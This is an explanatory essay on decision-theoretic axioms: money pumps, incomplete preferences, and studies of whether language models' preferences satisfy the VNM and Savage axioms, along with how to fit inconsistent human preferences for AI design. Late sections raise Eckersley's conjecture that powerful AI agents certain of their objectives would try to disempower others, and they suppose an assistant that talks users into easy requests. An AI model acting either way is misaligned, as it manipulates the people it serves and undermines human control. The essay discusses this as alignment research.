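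Before the draw, the agent pays a franc to swap C for D. If the number is 11 or lower, D is now a 10/11 chance of 500 million, and the agent pays another franc to swap it for a certain 100 million. It ends up with what C would have given it, minus two francs. If the number is higher, it gets nothing, as it would have with C, and has lost one franc. An agent with the opposite preference about the 10/11 chance would lose money to a similar pump built from A and B.

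An agent that foresaw the second swap would keep its first franc, but foresight can also cost it money. Suppose it owns D and knows that someone will offer it the second swap, D for C, for free. It expects to accept, so it pays a franc to prevent the offer, even though it could have kept D for nothing by refusing.

Both arguments assume that, after the first stage, the agent evaluates its remaining options as if it were starting afresh. An agent that chose the best plan at the start and carried it out would lose nothing, even though it violated independence. People find it difficult to keep to such a plan when they are offered a guaranteed fortune, but a designer could program a machine not to reconsider.

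The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* gives a reason to doubt that competition favours independence. People who fear a drought spend money preparing for it, so if none comes they have less money and influence than they otherwise would. The possibility of a drought therefore changes what the economy produces when there isn't one, which violates independence. Yet economies get better at producing things over time. The post concedes that it has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but notes that we also lack one of how a VNM agent keeps its goals intact.

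### Thornley's argument about completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, although AI researchers have often appealed to theorems to support that claim. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show which preferences a utility function can represent, but they aren't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

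Money-pump arguments for the axioms remain, but an opponent can reject their premises. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four VNM axioms in 2022. Those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, matters most.

The graduate in the earlier example can't rank law against music, even when law pays an extra $500 a year. Suppose an AI has her preferences and starts with the law career that pays the extra $500. A trader offers to swap it for music, and then to swap music for law without the $500. The AI doesn't prefer what it has in either case, so it may accept both swaps and end up $500 a year worse off.

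But nothing forces it to accept, whereas the holiday AI had to act on its preferences at every step. Thornley proposes a policy that removes the danger by having the AI never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An AI that has given up the law career with the extra $500 can keep music but can't accept law without the $500.

He also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C when C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent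 wouldn't have moved on.

The policy gives less protection when the agent doesn't know what is coming. Lederman's consumer has no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. On Monday she is offered four apples for two oranges, and on Tuesday four oranges for two apples. She may refuse both, since she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has. Together the trades would have given her two more of each fruit. If she had known on Monday about Tuesday's offer, the policy would have made her accept at least one trade. A consumer with a fixed exchange rate would accept at least one even without knowing, because whatever her rate is, at least one of the trades is worth taking.

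Thornley attributes losses like this to the agent's ignorance. That is a good reason not to call the consumer's preferences irrational, but it is less reassuring as a prediction about AI, because training that rewards results will penalise the loss whatever caused it. Training could therefore push an AI towards complete preferences even though no money pump forces the agent to adopt them.

Another objection is that the policy makes the AI's choices depend on its past. Two copies with the same preferences and options could choose differently because one had turned something down the day before. Anyone who thinks an AI's goals should depend only on the state of the world will dislike this. But people's choices also depend on their past when they keep promises or stick to plans, and it is hard to see why a capable machine couldn't do the same.

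Thornley's argument doesn't undermine the money pump against cyclic preferences, because the holiday AI had a strict preference between every pair of cities. But that money pump shows only that strict preferences shouldn't form a cycle, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity when some options are incomparable.

### Axioms that no finite series of bets can test

*Revealed Rationality* notes that continuity conditions do not restrict choices from finite collections of options. An agent that would not accept any chance of death for $10 behaves, in any finite series of choices, like one that gives death an enormous but finite weight. P6 likewise does not restrict choices from finite collections.

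A breach of P7 is even harder to exploit. The first six axioms already make an agent rank finite gambles by expected utility, and any finite package of finite gambles is itself a finite gamble. If the agent evaluates the whole package, it will never accept a certain loss, so a bookmaker who deals only in finite gambles can't exploit the breach. Lin lost $50 in two decisions only because she already owned a St. Petersburg ticket.

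### Infinitely many bets

Vann McGee's argument for bounded utility uses finite gambles, but infinitely many of them. In the version that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers these bets, with payoffs here in units of utility:

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
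| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every bet is favourable, but an agent that takes them all loses 1 for certain. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, the agent gains 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utility.

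The first ten bets alone have an expected value of almost 2. They give a 1/1,024 chance of winning 3,069 and a 511/512 chance of losing 1. Each further bet makes the big prize larger and less likely, and with infinitely many bets there is no big prize left.

In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky replied that the value of taking all the bets isn't the limit of the values of taking the first n, so the right choice needn't be the limit either. There is no best number of bets to take, just as there is no best answer if someone offers to pay you any whole number of dollars you name. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that the point of maximising expected value is that a series of good choices should add up to a good result. He argued that bounding utility restores this, whereas Yudkowsky was accepting Dutch books as rational.

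Yudkowsky answered that bounded utility doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed 1, and it can take 0.5 today, 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point with a story about an apple. Satan cuts it into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every piece, she takes them all and is expelled. The story involves no probabilities, and since there is only one apple, Eve's utility can be bounded.

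They conclude that when Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete plans and need not choose the better option for each piece. McGee's gambler can likewise take some large finite number of bets. If Eve decides about one piece at a time, she is safe if she can bind herself to a plan. If she can't, and her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, they accept that she may be perfectly rational and still lose the Garden.

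Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting the idea that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it befalls only agents who can't bind themselves. The idea has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. For instance, it would excuse the holiday AI, which also needed only to bind itself. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* finds that Eve's situation closely resembles having intransitive preferences, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

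Whoever is right about binding, infinite series of bets are poor evidence for P7, because a series like Adams's can also lead agents that satisfy P7 to a sure loss.

### Preferences in larger language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that AI systems come to satisfy some of the axioms without anyone designing them to. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

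They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fitted utilities predicted a model's other choices more accurately the larger the model was. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. If a model had answered by tossing coins, a quarter of them would have.

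Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility. They used a model's choices to estimate its utility for a lottery, then compared this with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. The two values were closer in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

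Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how confidently a model chose and whether it chose consistently when they varied the question, and both increased with model size. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it is unable to rank the options. A better test would add a small bonus, like the graduate's extra $500, to one of two options that a model chooses about equally often, and check whether the model then chooses that option more often.

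Coherent preferences can still be bad ones. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Testing the four VNM axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested each of the VNM axioms separately and let models answer "Indifferent". Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. Non-reasoning models often failed even basic requirements.

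To test completeness, the researchers asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, and counted a violation if the answer changed or the model labeled the options incomparable. To test transitivity, they looked for preference cycles among three options. Both tests included moral choices as well as choices about money.

The other two tests measure something narrower than the axioms. For independence, the researchers mixed two lotteries with a third and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same. But they had told the model to maximise its monetary gain, and that instruction determines every answer. A model that made Allais's choices without the instruction could still pass by doing the arithmetic.

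For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0 to 100% in five-point steps and expected the model to switch only once. An agent that refused any risk of getting $10 would also switch only once, at 100%, although its preferences violate continuity. The test therefore can't detect the absolute priorities that continuity forbids, though it can catch erratic answers.

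### How stable the answers are

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied the probabilities behind models' answers. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investments with different average returns and risks, answering with a single letter. They could read the scores directly for seven models. For the other five, they relied on repeated answers or on probabilities disclosed by the provider.

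They scored the models from 0 to 1 on several tests. One offered the same investment as both A and B, in which case each letter should be equally likely. Another added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't change the odds between them. Some of the results were:

| Model | Treats identical options alike | Avoids cycles | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
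| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

All twelve models favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and most ranked investments with almost no cycles. But when the two options were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out this bias in their test for cycles by averaging over both orders of the options. A model's ranking was therefore fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences was not, and the layout of the question could decide the answer when the model was nearly indifferent.

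These tests cover less of the VNM axioms than their names suggest. The "completeness" test measures whether a model answers with one of the permitted letters, and the "independence" test concerns the irrelevant third option and does not mix lotteries. The models also answered without reasoning first, which Tak and colleagues found makes a large difference.

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned the smaller Llama model towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both. So a developer can deliberately change at least some of a model's preferences.

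*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found less consistency in moral choices. It tested five models at six levels of severity, with the options in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 sets, but the model chose decisively, with probabilities of at least 90%, in only eight of those. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting ten of its twelve sets.

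This conflicts with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* less than it seems to, because one inconsistent choice can make a whole set of choices inconsistent even if nearly all triples are free of cycles. *Utility Engineering* also averaged over the order of the options, while the moral test counted each order separately. Averaging is sensible for measuring what a model tends to prefer, but it can hide order-dependent choices that a trader could exploit by choosing the order in which to present the options.

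In *Revealed Rationality* (2025), Chadwick and colleagues observed that a trader could use Dutch books to exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps to exploit their intransitive preferences.

### What the questions measure

These answers may reveal little about preferences. In one test, Tak and colleagues asked a model to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but it then answered "$30". The choice may have reflected a guess about what the questioner wanted.

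Small changes to a prompt can also replace one set of preferences with another. When Tak and colleagues asked models to act as if they were mildly afraid, the models never gambled, whatever the odds, but still satisfied the axioms almost as often as before. A model may therefore be coherent within each role but have no single utility function across roles. *Revealed Rationality* recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions. This is a reasonable way to find inconsistencies, but it leaves open which role's preferences the model will act on.

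*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that classical tests of rational choice are difficult to apply to language models because they assume one agent with explicit budgets. Tests of language models have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. The survey also describes training methods that deliberately drop transitivity so that a model can reflect a group's cyclic preferences. Nobody had yet run the standard consistency tests on models trained this way.

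Developers could also train models to obey some of the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising a model by the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, a bookmaker can stake 50 cents against each outcome. The model pays 30 cents for one bet and 25 cents for the other, and gets back 50 cents whatever the weather. The bookmaker is guaranteed 5 cents, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero only when the stated probabilities are coherent.

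### Savage's probabilities and P7

Most tests of beliefs ask models to state probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for example, checks whether a model gives an event the same probability under different descriptions, whether it ever gives an event a higher probability than a broader one that contains it, and whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Savage's probabilities come from choices between bets, and a model could state coherent probabilities but bet as if it held others. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) is about this possible mismatch.

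Two of the experiments come closer to testing Savage's axioms. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in larger models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. This tests beliefs and utilities together, but it doesn't derive the probabilities from bets. Tak and colleagues offered a reasoning model a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds, and it strongly favoured the known odds. This resembles Ellsberg's urn, but a model that thought the unknown odds were below 50% would make the same choice. The experiment would show a violation of P2 only if the model avoided the unknown odds whichever side it could bet on.

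Researchers could apply Savage's method by asking a model to choose between a bet on rain and bets on sequences of coin flips. The method closes in on the point where the model is indifferent, and Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position affects the choice most there. Researchers would therefore have to ask every question in both orders, and might still get only a rough probability.

None of these experiments tests P7. The nearest evidence concerns how the fitted utilities grow with quantity. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about N units of a good, such as N lives saved, the utilities often closely followed a·ln(N) + b, for constants a and b. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a model whose utility followed this curve for all N would violate Savage's axioms. But over any range of quantities that researchers could test, some bounded function would fit the answers just as well.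 For example, 1,000 × (1 − N^(−0.001)) never reaches 1,000, and it stays within 1% of ln(N) for N up to a million.

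## Fitting inconsistent human preferences to each set of axioms

An AI doesn't have to satisfy all the axioms, but a designer may want it to because a machine with a known utility function is easier to predict. The function has to come from human choices, which rarely fit any utility function exactly. The designer can find the nearest function and treat the mismatch as error, ask people to revise their choices, or keep a range of functions that fit fairly well.

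### Treating the mismatch as error

Developers of language models already fit the nearest function. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption behind such methods, which is that people maximise utility with some noise. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

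e^(β·EU(c)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

This model can't represent Allais's choices, because the difference in expected utility between A and B always equals the difference between C and D. The model therefore predicts that people choose A over B as often as they choose C over D. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 40% choose C. The best fit predicts 55% for both. An AI that maximises the fitted function will choose A and C for everybody, even though 60% of people chose D. If the data come from one person who chose A and D, the best fit gives each choice a probability of 50%, even if she felt strongly about both.

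We can't tell from choices alone how much of a person's behaviour is error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well. Her behaviour also fits a person who is trying to frustrate her own preferences. The designer therefore needs a theory of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest attributing errors to limited time and mental effort, which would give more weight to decisions made after long thought. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't justify correcting people who still make Allais's choices after thinking hard about them.

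The results also depend on which questions people answer. As Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, point out, a program that checked the VNM axioms one at a time would find nothing wrong with Allais's choices. Independence connects the two choices only through a third, between a certain 100 million and a 10/11 chance of 500 million, which nobody asked about. A test that Peter Fishburn published in 1975 does catch the problem. For each choice, we subtract the probabilities in the rejected lottery from those in the chosen one:

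| Choice | Nothing | 100 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| D over C | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |

Some utility function fits the choices if and only if no weighted average of the rows is zero in every column. Here the simple average is zero in every column, so no utility function fits.

If researchers draw the prizes at random from a continuous range, the rows almost never cancel, because nearly every prize needs its own column. Some utility function then fits whatever people choose. Lim and Strzalecki checked the largest collection of choices between lotteries, which used random prizes, and found no violations of expected utility among 4,741 people. They then made the test somewhat stricter by requiring that more money be better. Under this test, 2,035 of these people had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of those committed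 one. But the stricter test still can't detect Allais's pattern, and neither can a model trained on such data. A designer who wants to know whether people's values fit a utility function has to include questions chosen to expose violations.

### How far people are from expected utility

One simple measure of distance, the Houtman–Maks index, counts how many choices we must discard before a utility function fits the rest. Another, the Afriat index, measures what fraction of a budget a person wastes through inconsistent purchases. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves that if we allow any continuous utility function that increases with consumption, every such index either can jump after a tiny change in the data or gives some inconsistent data a perfect score. With several standard measures, there may also be no best-fitting function, because some other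 function always fits slightly better. These problems disappear if we consider only risk-averse expected utility functions. A best-fitting function then exists, though it may still fit poorly.

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures the distance in odds. It uses three experiments in which people divided money between two accounts at 25 sets of prices, knowing that each account had a 50% chance of paying out. Suppose a dollar in account 1 costs twice as much as a dollar in account 2, but a woman buys more of account 1. A risk-averse person who maximised expected utility at even odds would not do that. Her choice makes sense only if she acts as though account 1 were at least twice as likely to pay.

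The distance, e, is the smallest number for which all her choices fit expected utility if she may misjudge the odds by a factor of up to 1 + e each time. The choice above requires an e of at least 1. We get the same e if we suppose instead that she misread the prices or that her utility fluctuated.

Only five participants made choices that fitted expected utility exactly. Among the other 3,719, the median e was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the three experiments. A typical participant therefore acted, in their worst-fitting choice, as though a 50% chance were more than 75%. Many people whose choices fitted some utility function perfectly were still far from expected utility. Younger people, employed people and those who did better on cognitive tests were closer to expected utility on average.

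These distances depend on the task. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), 26% of participants made 75 decisions that all fitted a single ranking of the options. For 65% of that group, or about one in six of all participants, every decision also fitted expected utility.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that people came about as close to expected utility with unknown odds as with known ones. They analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money between three assets. One asset had a known one-in-three chance of paying, and the other two had unknown chances. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly, and only 29% of people came close enough that cutting their budgets by less than a tenth would remove the conflict. For a broad class of models that includes the worst-case rule, 68% came that close.

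Dembo and colleagues also compared two alternatives to expected utility. One, which uses a mixture of the worst and best cases, fitted 43% of people better. The other, which keeps a single set of probabilities but allows violations of independence, fitted 45% better. A designer who imposes expected utility on everyone will therefore be correcting quite different departures from it in different people.

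### When a near fit is good enough

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that someone who nearly satisfies independence has preferences close to expected utility. They rate each lottery by the probability p at which the person is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. Under independence, the rating of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their ratings, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. If the ratings always come within ε of this rule, some expected utility function differs from them by less than (k − 1)ε for any lottery with k prizes. An AI that maximises that function can therefore never choose an option rated more than 2(k − 1)ε below the person's favourite.

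In one example similar to Allais's, people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. According to one estimate of how people weigh probabilities, raising the 25% chance to 27% would reverse the second preference. If ε were 0.02 everywhere, the AI's choice between lotteries with up to three prizes would leave the person less than 0.08 worse off.

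How serious a loss of 0.08 is depends on the prizes, because the scale runs from the worst prize to the best. If the worst is a catastrophe, the loss is as bad as swapping an 8% chance of the best outcome for an 8% chance of catastrophe. The worst-case rule that explains Ellsberg's choices has no similar guarantee. Chambers and Echenique show that their theorems don't provide an expected-utility approximation to it, because its departures from independence grow in proportion to the stakes.

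### Revising choices or keeping a range

A correction is easier to defend if people make it themselves. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, 60% of participants accepted all six axioms they saw, and 39% did so while rejecting every reversed version. These people seem to want to follow the axioms. But participants left unresolved nearly half of the conflicts between their choices and the independence axiom, so the designer would still have to decide how to handle those.

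The method can also bias people towards the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues showed people only where their choices conflicted with the axioms. In the experiment that gave people arguments both for and against independence, however, the number of violators hardly changed. A designer who presents only one side may therefore get more agreement with the axioms than is justified.

Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a range of functions instead. They choose a standard of fit and call one option robustly preferred to another if every function that meets the standard ranks it at least as high. This works even when no function fits best.

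Suppose the designer can't choose N for the donor who values lives without limit, and so keeps every bounded function of the earlier form with N between 10 billion and 10¹⁵. Under all these functions, a 64% chance of saving a large enough number of people is better than saving 10 billion for certain, while a 0.0005% chance is worse, however many people it might save. For chances between 0.001% and 63%, the ranking depends on N once the number of people is large enough, so the AI has to ask the donor or follow some other rule.

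An AI that acts only where its utility functions agree violates completeness, so it satisfies none of the three sets of axioms. If it averages the functions instead, it satisfies the axioms, but the average is a single utility function whose weights the designer must choose. That choice may be as arbitrary as picking one of the functions at the start.

### One person under three sets of axioms

Suppose a woman makes the usual choices in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, can't rank a career in law against one in music, and values each additional life saved equally, however many are saved. We also offer her a St. Petersburg gamble that saves 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The designer wants to keep as many of her preferences as possible.

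| Her preference | VNM axioms | P1 to P6 | P1 to P7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's choices | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Ellsberg's choices | Kept only if the AI assigns no probability to black | Lost | Lost |
| No ranking of law and music | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Lives without limit, in finite gambles | Kept | Kept | Lost when the numbers are large enough |
| Value of the St. Petersburg gamble | The theorem gives no answer | Finite, but otherwise undetermined | Its expected utility, with a bounded function |

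The person's Allais choices and her lack of a ranking between the two careers conflict with axioms that all the systems share. Her Ellsberg choices conflict with the VNM axioms only if the AI assigns a probability to drawing black. If it does, the closest fit sets that probability at one in three, which makes the options in each choice equally good, as happened with her Allais choices. To rank the two careers, the designer has to invent an exchange rate. Dropping P7 accommodates her concern for lives but none of these other preferences.

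The systems differ most over the St. Petersburg gamble. Under the VNM axioms, the designer can leave it out or add a rule for it. Under P1 to P6, she has to rank it, and she can't rank it above saving every finite number of lives. If she did, adding one life to the first prize would improve the gamble, but however finely she split the states, losing the prizes in one of the parts would outweigh that improvement, which P6 forbids. She could still rank the gamble as equal to saving ten people, or ten million.

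P7 gives a definite answer once the designer has chosen a function. With the earlier function and N at 10 billion, the gamble is as good as saving about 33 people for certain. Each prize adds about one life to the gamble's value until the prizes reach billions, after which they add very little. Doubling N adds only about one life, so even an N of 10²⁰ gives a value of about 67. She may mind this correction least, because few people would give up saving thousands of people for certain to take a gamble with a seven-in-eight chance of saving at most eight.

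### Is it legitimate to correct preferences?

The commenters cousin_it and Said Achmiz debated this in an online discussion of bounded utility. cousin_it thought that getting an AI to optimise inconsistent values correctly would be even harder than building a safe AI, and proposed looking for consistent values close to our own. In cousin_it's view, consistency has a large benefit, because it lets us prove things about the system, and little downside, because it requires only a ranking of possible worlds. If some world seems acceptable to us, we can rank it first and a consistent AI with unlimited power can bring it about, so a consistent system can reach any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent one can.

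That argument works for an AI that can bring about any world it likes. An AI with limited power has to choose between gambles, so it needs an attitude to risk as well as a ranking of worlds. Allais and the donor are being asked to change their attitude to risk.

Achmiz thought the proposal was dangerous. People looking for values close to ours would be tempted to call a set of values close because it was easy to program. And optimising values that are merely close to ours could move them further and further from ours.

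Chambers and Echenique's result suggests when the second worry applies. If the fitted function is never off by more than a fixed amount, the AI's choices fall short of the best available option by at most twice that amount, however hard it optimises. But we can only check the fit against choices people have already made, while a powerful AI will search for options nobody has considered.

Suppose an AI scores 1,000 plans, and each score is the plan's real value plus an independent error, both drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning plan scores 4.6, but half of that is error. Its real value averages 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the best plan and 0 for a plan picked at random. Approximately correct values are therefore useful if the errors are modest for every plan. If unusual plans can have enormous errors, the AI will tend to pick those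 plans, and the winning score may be almost entirely error.

Achmiz also asked how inconsistent preferences could be worse if our preferences are themselves the standard. Achmiz accepted a higher-order preference for consistency as a possible reason, but wanted people to state it openly. Achmiz accepted transitivity but not the other three VNM axioms, and reported violating independence and continuity even after years of reflection. Another participant replied that apparent conflicts usually come from unfinished thinking, and that enough reflection would reveal one consistent set of preferences. The experiments support this reply for transitivity but support Achmiz on independence.

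### Objectives that stay uncertain

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that even ranking possible worlds has a high price. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain widely held intuitions. In one version, the following four judgements conflict:

1. Some population of equally and extremely happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
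2. It is no worse to make all the happy people happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living.
3. If enough people are badly off, it is no worse to replace the unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the worst-off were.
4. It is better to raise everyone in an equal population to the same higher level of welfare.

If we start from the happy population and apply the last three judgements, we reach a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. This population is better than the first, which contradicts the first judgement. The conflict involves no gambles, so it arises even without independence or P7. An AI that learns a single ranking from human feedback must violate at least one of the judgements.

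Eckersley would rather give the AI uncertain objectives. One way is to use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if three of them held, transitivity would settle the fourth. Another way is to spread probability over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. If m judgements conflict in this way, at least one must have a probability of violation of 1/m or more.

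The AI still has to decide what to do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option. If the AI can estimate how likely each action is to be best, it could take the likeliest one when its lead is large enough and otherwise ask for supervision. None of these rules is ideal, as Eckersley accepts, and asking may be impossible when a decision is urgent.

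Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce this difference, because an AI that averages its possible utility functions and expects to learn nothing more about them behaves like an AI with a single function. Any extra tolerance has to come from the prospect of learning more about its utility function, or from a rule other than averaging.

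### Consistency within a task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as the standard for AI. They build on Thornley's argument that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, but go further and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. They add that many utility functions are too hard to maximise. For instance, a function might depend on the shortest route through many cities, which no known method can find quickly in every case. An agent with limited computing power would have to approximate, and might then break the axioms. Expected utility also predicts little by itself, because even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function.

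Another concern is that an AI with complete preferences may influence people who have not yet formed their own. If it has already ranked two careers, or two ways of organising society, it may steer people towards one of them. One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should instead have complete preferences within each task but none between tasks.

Suppose an assistant can score 10 on easy requests but at most 6 on hard ones. If it maximises its total score, it has a reason to talk its user into making easy requests. If it can't compare a day of easy requests with a day of hard ones, it has no such reason, but it can still do its best on whatever the user asks. An assistant of this second kind would satisfy the VNM axioms within each task and violate completeness overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to build one at scale, and that AI systems with complete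 preferences might also be made safe.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* questions independence and notes that an agent that satisfies only completeness, transitivity and continuity still has a function that ranks every lottery, although the function need not be an expected value. A designer could therefore fit Buchak's formula and let the woman keep Allais's choices. The AI would rank every option consistently, but to avoid money pumps it would have to stick to its plans.
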